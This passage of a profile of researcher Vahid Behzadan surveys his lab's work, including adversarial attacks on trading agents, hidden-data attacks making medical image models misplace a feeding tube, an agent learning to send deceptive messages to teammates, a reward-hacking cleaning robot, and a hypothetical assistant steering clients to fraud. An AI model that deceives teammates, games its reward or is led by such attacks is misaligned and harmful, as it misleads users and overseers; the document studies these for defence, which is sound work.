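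The equations for Snake have no such extra signal. The drug's points are ordinary reward, and once the agent has learned what the drug is worth, the error is zero and the value stops rising. This is closer to the theory of "rational addiction" that the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy put forward in 1988, in which a user stays addicted because the immediate loss from quitting outweighs the discounted benefits. Redish offered his model as an alternative to that theory and called addiction "inherently irrational". The Snake paper explains Redish's model accurately, but it analyses the kind of addiction he was arguing against.

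The definition is also too broad, because both inequalities hold for any choice in which an immediate gain outweighs a later loss. For example, a person who eats the last sandwich in the house has less food left in the kitchen, but may still be right to eat it.

Jerome Wakefield's "harmful dysfunction" test, which Redish applied to addiction in 2021, is one way to decide whether a condition is a disorder. The condition must be harmful by a society's standards and involve a system that isn't working as it was meant to. The Snake agents scored badly, but their learning algorithm was doing what Q-learning is supposed to do. The obvious cure would be to lower the drug's reward or raise the discount factor, which an engineer would call fixing a badly set reward.

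Behzadan and colleagues could reasonably reply that human addiction needn't start with a broken part either. As Redish pointed out, the brain's opioid receptors did not evolve to respond to heroin, but they do. A badly chosen reward might be to an agent what heroin is to a brain, in which case the system as a whole isn't working as its designers intended. Redish also attributed addiction to failures in "decision-making algorithms", a description that could apply to a program without rewording.

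That reply supports the analogy but doesn't show that it is useful. The original argument was that psychiatric methods would help where direct analysis fails, but in Snake a few lines of algebra are enough to find the fault. To show its value, the approach would have to work on systems whose learned goals nobody can write down. Psychiatry's own categories are also less settled than the proposal implies. Redish's 2021 chapter sorts computational theories of addiction into three families and treats each as a different way decision-making can fail. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* goes further and suggests that the prevailing models, including those based on RL, may not fit the experience of people with addiction.

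### Press coverage and later work

Axios soon covered the proposal in *AI might need a therapist, too* (June 2018), which opened with the idea that an AI that learned to think like a person might become depressed. Behzadan was more modest, telling Axios that even fairly basic algorithms could behave like a person with cognitive issues and that the research might also improve our understanding of human psychology. The article's main example was a cleaning robot that makes messes to earn a reward for tidying them up. Axios also noted that the more complex disorders were only thought experiments.

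After moving to the University of New Haven, Behzadan discussed the idea in the Data Skeptic podcast episode *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety in AGI*. Other writers also brought the comparison between wireheading and addiction to a general audience, including Moynihan and Sandberg in *Wireheading*, an article and podcast episode for The Conversation.

The nearest thing to the catalogue that Behzadan and colleagues asked for is *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025). It describes 32 AI dysfunctions, with diagnostic criteria and suggested treatments modelled on human therapies. "Obsessive-Computational Disorder", for instance, is a tendency to get stuck in needless loops of reasoning. Watson and Hessami stress that the psychiatric terms are only an analogy. They chose psychiatry partly because the brain is a complex adaptive system, an argument Behzadan and colleagues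 also made in 2018. But they cite nothing by Behzadan, Munir or Yampolskiy in their 61 references, and do not list addiction as a dysfunction.

They also tested the catalogue on 12 volunteers, who matched 20 short case descriptions to diagnoses. On average, a volunteer chose the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. The test was easy because each case came with only three options and some descriptions nearly stated the answer. One description ended with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the options was "Lies about its own reasoning process". Another case was an ordinary software bug, a caching error that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The volunteers' agreement shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that the labels pick out real conditions with distinct causes.

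More recent work has tried to address causes more directly. *M-CARE* (2026) presents 20 case reports and sorts conditions by mechanism rather than symptom, so that a diagnosis suggests whether to change a model's instructions or retrain it. *Computational Dysfunction* (2026) compares language models' failures with two markers of clinical psychopathy, and treats deception and manipulation as products of how the models are built. Both pursue aims set out in the 2018 paper, but that doesn't establish that they developed from it. People were already comparing AI failures to mental illness before 2018, and Watson and Hessami trace the word "robopsychology" to Isaac Asimov's fiction.

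Other researchers have asked what evidence would show that a machine has something like a human disorder. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) argues that researchers must find the computations behind a disorder inside the model, because odd behaviour alone is not enough. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets out three requirements: something in the machine's history must have changed it, a process shared with people must be the only explanation for the change, and an experiment must show which human process it is by testing a point on which theories disagree.

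The Snake experiment meets the first requirement, since the agents trained with the drug behaved differently from the baseline. It does not meet the second, because a harder game or poor exploration could explain the results. For the third, a suitable disagreement had existed since 2004, when Redish published a model predicting that users become less sensitive to the drug's price as they gain experience. Rational addiction theory predicts that they respond to price much as they do for any other reward. Behzadan and colleagues could have tested these predictions by deducting points from their agents for taking the drug at different stages of training.

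## What has he done at the University of New Haven?

Behzadan calls the SAIL lab's subject the "science of making bad decisions", meaning decisions by people as well as machines, according to the university news article *University’s SAIL Lab Enables Researchers to Navigate Sea of Opportunities* (Chmiel, 2024). In January 2024 the lab had more than half a dozen students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. One of them, Arshad Badfar, was studying how attacks affect brain-computer interfaces, which people can use to control wheelchairs and artificial limbs.

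The lab's research topics have largely followed those of its doctoral students. Nancirose Piazza, who worked on deception among groups of agents, co-wrote the papers on trading and on misleading messages. Bibek Upadhayay wrote with Behzadan about language models, after a 2021 paper on using public information to combat human trafficking, which GrantForward lists. Binesh Sadanandan, an engineer at the medical device maker Medtronic, is lead author on the medical papers. One of Behzadan's first projects at New Haven, however, was with a colleague in digital forensics, Ibrahim Baggili.

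### Investigating an AI failure

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) proposed the name "AI forensics" for the tools and procedures needed to investigate AI failures. Most AI safety research is about preventing failures, but Baggili and Behzadan assumed that some would happen anyway, and that someone would then have to explain them to a court, an insurer or the police. An investigator would need to find out what sequence of events led to the failure, whether anyone caused it on purpose, who was responsible and whether they could have prevented it.

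A technically correct explanation might not be enough. Since 1993, American federal courts have judged scientific evidence partly by whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has been through peer review and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Baggili and Behzadan wanted AI forensics to meet the same standard. They sorted the evidence by where an investigator would find it:

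| Source | Examples of evidence | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The algorithm and its settings; the data or simulated environment, with a history of changes | A badly chosen objective, unrepresentative data or deliberate tampering |
| Hardware and software platform | Memory, disks, network equipment, sensors and motors | A random error in memory or a faulty sensor |
| Application | Records of queries, logins and file use | Attempts to manipulate the system from outside |
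| Model | Weights, internal activity and behaviour in a controlled test | A substituted model or a hidden trigger |

Several of these ideas apply Behzadan's earlier work on attacks to a new purpose. If investigators can't see inside a model, they can train a replica and study that, much as an attacker would. But a replica only approximates the original, and Baggili and Behzadan acknowledged that evidence from one would need a measure of its uncertainty. They also suggested using watermarks, including the kind Behzadan had designed with Hsu, to check that a model is the one its owner released. Because someone might forge or damage a watermark, they thought a hash, a short code computed from the model's file, could be more reliable. A hash changes if even one weight changes, so it can detect tampering but can't recognise a stolen copy that the thief has retrained.

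The paper is a plan for a field. It contains no worked case or tested tool, so it has no error rate that could be presented in court. Baggili and Behzadan also expected criminals to plant false evidence, and they worried that complex models might never be explainable. They suggested addressing the second problem with simpler descriptions of a system's behaviour, such as the psychopathological approach.

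Other researchers have since adopted the name. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) credit Baggili and Behzadan with naming the field in this sense and call their taxonomy "a useful map". They add that the taxonomy centres on the model and barely covers the stored documents and records of actions that matter in recent incidents. This criticism is mostly fair, although the 2019 paper did include application logs.

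Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate what has changed with the example of a financial firm that uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned its training data. The firm can examine its own logs and the documents the assistant consulted, but not the model's weights, while an outside regulator may see only the harmful answers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore organise the field by what an investigator can access. They also think the field has become more fragmented since 2019.

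*FALC* (2026), another research agenda, divides the field more finely. It treats each pairing of a question with a piece of evidence as a separate area of expertise. Researchers are still working out how to organize the field seven years after Baggili and Behzadan's proposal.

### Attacks on trading agents

In October 2020 the lab applied the attacks from Behzadan's doctoral work to agents that trade on financial markets. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) imagined an attacker who intercepts market data on its way to the agent. Such interception was plausible because an earlier security review had found that 64% of the trading applications it covered sent login or trading data without encryption. The agent's reward depends on its account balance, which is harder for an attacker to reach.

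Faghan and colleagues tested two DQN agents. The simpler one traded a single share at a time, using minute-by-minute Russian stock prices, and could only buy, sell or wait. The other ran on TensorTrade, an open-source framework that people also use for real trading. It started with $10,000 and ten bitcoins, and it had 181 possible actions, because it also chose how much to trade and when to cut its losses. They assumed that the attacker knew each network's weights.

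When they used the fast gradient sign method to alter the simple agent's data at every opportunity, about two-thirds of the attempts changed its action. On the TensorTrade agent, 236 of 242 attempts failed, but the standard was stricter, since an attack succeeded only if it changed the type of action, such as from buying to selling. A second method failed in 240 of 246 attempts.

Even so, the TensorTrade agent's reward fell sharply, and Faghan and colleagues concluded that the attacks had harmed the agent. But the reward is a poor guide to the harm. It was based on the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's excess return by its volatility, so it can become enormous when prices barely move. In one of the untargeted tests, the total reward fell by more than 100 million points while the agent's net worth stayed within 100 (presumably dollars) of its value without the attack. Targeted attacks,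 which aimed for a particular wrong action, cost the agent more, up to roughly 2,000. Faghan and colleagues acknowledged that reward and net worth didn't always move together.

The least demanding attack they tried may be the most worrying in practice. The attacker delays the latest prices by one time step, so the agent always acts on slightly old information. This takes almost no computing power and no knowledge of the network, and the false data look normal because they were true a moment ago. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023), which cites the 2020 paper, used a second trading agent as the adversary.

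### Deciding which messages to trust

Agents that work in a team often share what they can see. In 2020, Jan Blumenkamp and Amanda Prorok showed that a self-interested agent with access to the team's communication channel can learn to send misleading messages that help it and hurt the others. In *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023), Piazza and Behzadan proposed a defence based on "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for working out what someone else believes or intends.

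In their defence, each agent judges its neighbours by whether their actions fit their messages. Suppose a neighbour reports that there is unexplored ground to the east. The agent works out what it would do itself if it had seen that, and then watches what the neighbour does. It compares the two actions using its own estimate of their value:

difference = V(reported state, my action) − V(reported state, neighbour's action)

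If going east is worth 0.9 and the neighbour goes west, which is worth 0.2, the difference is 0.7. A difference above a fixed threshold counts against the neighbour. Every agent starts fully trusted, and its trust score then rises or falls by an amount that depends on its record so far. Piazza and Behzadan compared this to a credit history.

They tested the defence in a grid world where a team tries to cover as much of the map as possible. Three cooperative agents shared the map with one self-interested agent. They compared the defence with a filter that had learned what normal messages look like and rejected unusual ones. The two did about equally well at first. Then the cooperative agents trained for another 6 million steps alongside the self-interested one, and their messages changed. The filter began to reject honest messages because they no longer looked normal, while the theory-of-mind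 defence worked as well as before.

The defence did make mistakes, mostly by distrusting honest agents. It also requires an agent to see what its neighbours do, confirm where they are, and either share their policy or have access to it. The self-interested agent had learned its behaviour before the defence existed. An agent trained against the defence might learn to act in line with its own false messages just often enough to keep its neighbours' trust, but Piazza and Behzadan did not test for that.

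### Moderating text in 132 languages

By 2024 the lab was also studying language models, and that year Upadhayay and Behzadan published research showing that people could get around the models' safeguards. In April 2025 they released a defence, *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025), which labels text going into or out of a language model as safe or unsafe. Most such systems work best in English. X-Guard first translates the text into English, and a small model then writes a short assessment before labelling the text.

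To train it, they used several existing AI systems to classify about 100,000 texts. A text counted as unsafe if at least two of them labeled it unsafe. They then had about 39,000 responses translated into 132 languages, which produced 5 million examples for the translation part of the system.

X-Guard was right 97.2% of the time in English but only 70.4% of the time across all 132 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to bad translations. They compared X-Guard with the larger of two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3, which has more than twice as many parameters as X-Guard. X-Guard did better in English, German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, and worse in French (70.4% against 87.2%), Italian and Spanish. On 100 prompts modelled on the lab's earlier attack, X-Guard scored 83% and Llama Guard 62%.

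These figures probably overstate X-Guard's performance. The correct answers in the main test came from the same kind of AI jury that had labelled its training data, so its score partly measures how well it learned to reproduce such a jury's judgments, an advantage Llama Guard did not have. Upadhayay and Behzadan noted that human reviewers might have reached different verdicts, and that machine translation misses slang and harm specific to one culture.

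### Medical models that misread or ignore the image

Three months later the lab turned to models that answer questions about medical images. For *VSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2025) made more than 30,000 test cases from 5,000 chest X-rays by altering either the image or the question. Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 on eight kinds of weakness, such as giving away private information or following a malicious instruction, for a total of up to 32.

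In one case, Sadanandan and Behzadan asked a model where a patient's feeding tube ended. The correct answer was the lower oesophagus, but after they hid data in the image, the model placed the tube in the right side of the chest. A clinician who relied on such an answer could do serious harm. Of the five models they tested, Llama 3.2 was the most vulnerable. Its scores rose under attack by an average of 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o.

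The scores are less reliable than these examples. Sadanandan and Behzadan wrote in their methods section that the two judges' scores had an average correlation above 0.82 on all eight weaknesses, but in their results they gave a range of 0.22 to 0.76. The judges agreed least on how long an attack's effects last, which is also where Sadanandan and Behzadan reported the greatest vulnerability. They described the image changes as imperceptible, but these included grey patches and up to 20 arrows drawn on the X-ray, which a radiologist would surely notice.

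The lab's 2026 papers test whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, a simpler problem that involves no attacker. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical model. On 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, rewording flipped its answer 14.6% of the time. They analyzed the model's internal activity and used the results to guide extra training, which made its answers more consistent.

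Sadanandan and Behzadan argued in *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), however, that a model can give the same answer every time because it is ignoring the X-ray and guessing from the wording. They proposed checking each answer twice, once by rewording the question and once by taking the image away. An answer that stays the same in both checks is dangerous because it looks reliable to a doctor who only rewords the question.

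This check may be hard to apply to individual patients. According to the documentation for a small chest X-ray model, which cites Sadanandan's doctoral dissertation (2026), reliance on the image could be measured across a group of cases but not identified in any single case. In *Predictive Entropy Links Calibration and Paraphrase Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan traced flipped answers and misplaced confidence to a common cause.

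Newer models still have the problem. In August 2026, the lab's public leaderboard, *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan, Behzadan and colleagues, 2026), showed that leading models flipped their answers on about one in ten of its hardest pairs of questions. The rate on ordinary questions could be quite different.

### Connecticut's AI policy

Behzadan joined the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Working Group in 2023. This is probably the task force that the Hartford Business Journal says the state's General Assembly formed that year. The task force drafted legislation to protect people from the hazards and abuses of AI and to invest in the state's AI workforce. The bill failed because of concerns that it would stifle innovation, but the members stayed in touch, and the Connecticut AI Alliance grew out of their work.

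The Connecticut AI Alliance launched in March 2025 with 16 academic institutions and six community and nonprofit organisations. Behzadan is one of its founders. The University of New Haven names him alongside Ron Harichandran, its dean of engineering, and Jen Widness, who heads an association of the state's independent colleges. MeriTalk's *Connecticut Universities Organizations Form Connecticut AI Alliance* calls him a co-founder.

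According to EdTech Magazine's *16 Connecticut Higher Ed Institutions Join Statewide AI Alliance* (2025), the alliance plans joint research, worker training, help for AI start-ups and a statewide computing cluster. These plans resemble the workforce half of the failed bill more than its protections. Behzadan also spoke about coordination that year, telling the Hartford Business Journal that Connecticut had "quite a bit of momentum" in AI, but that nobody was fully directing it.

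By then he was a familiar voice in local media. *AI Alliance* (2025), a Melissa in the Morning radio episode from the week of the launch, introduced him as the show's cybersecurity expert.

### His views on AI risk

Behzadan discussed the larger risks of AI in an interview with the technology website Unite.AI. He argued that attackers will always be able to fool a model somehow, so defenders should try to make attacks more trouble than they are worth. This approach is common in computer security, and it sometimes leads to defenses outside the model. In the trading study, for instance, a time stamp that the attacker couldn't forge would let the agent's operator spot delayed prices.

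He also said that RL carries more physical risk than classification. An RL agent may control a car or a robot, while a classifier only produces a label. The lab's medical research complicates that view, because a wrong answer about a feeding tube can injure a patient if a clinician acts on it.

He thinks autonomous weapons are probably inevitable. In December 2023, he told Chmiel that the malicious use of AI particularly concerned him. In the same article, he was cautious about even well-intentioned regulation.

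He expected artificial general intelligence to arrive gradually and thought that people could keep such a system safe through its incentives and its access to resources. In January 2024, he hoped that the lab's research would help lawmakers write rules that encourage good behaviour and help create a society that doesn't reward deception. His Snake experiment illustrates how hard it is to get incentives right, even when designers control every reward.
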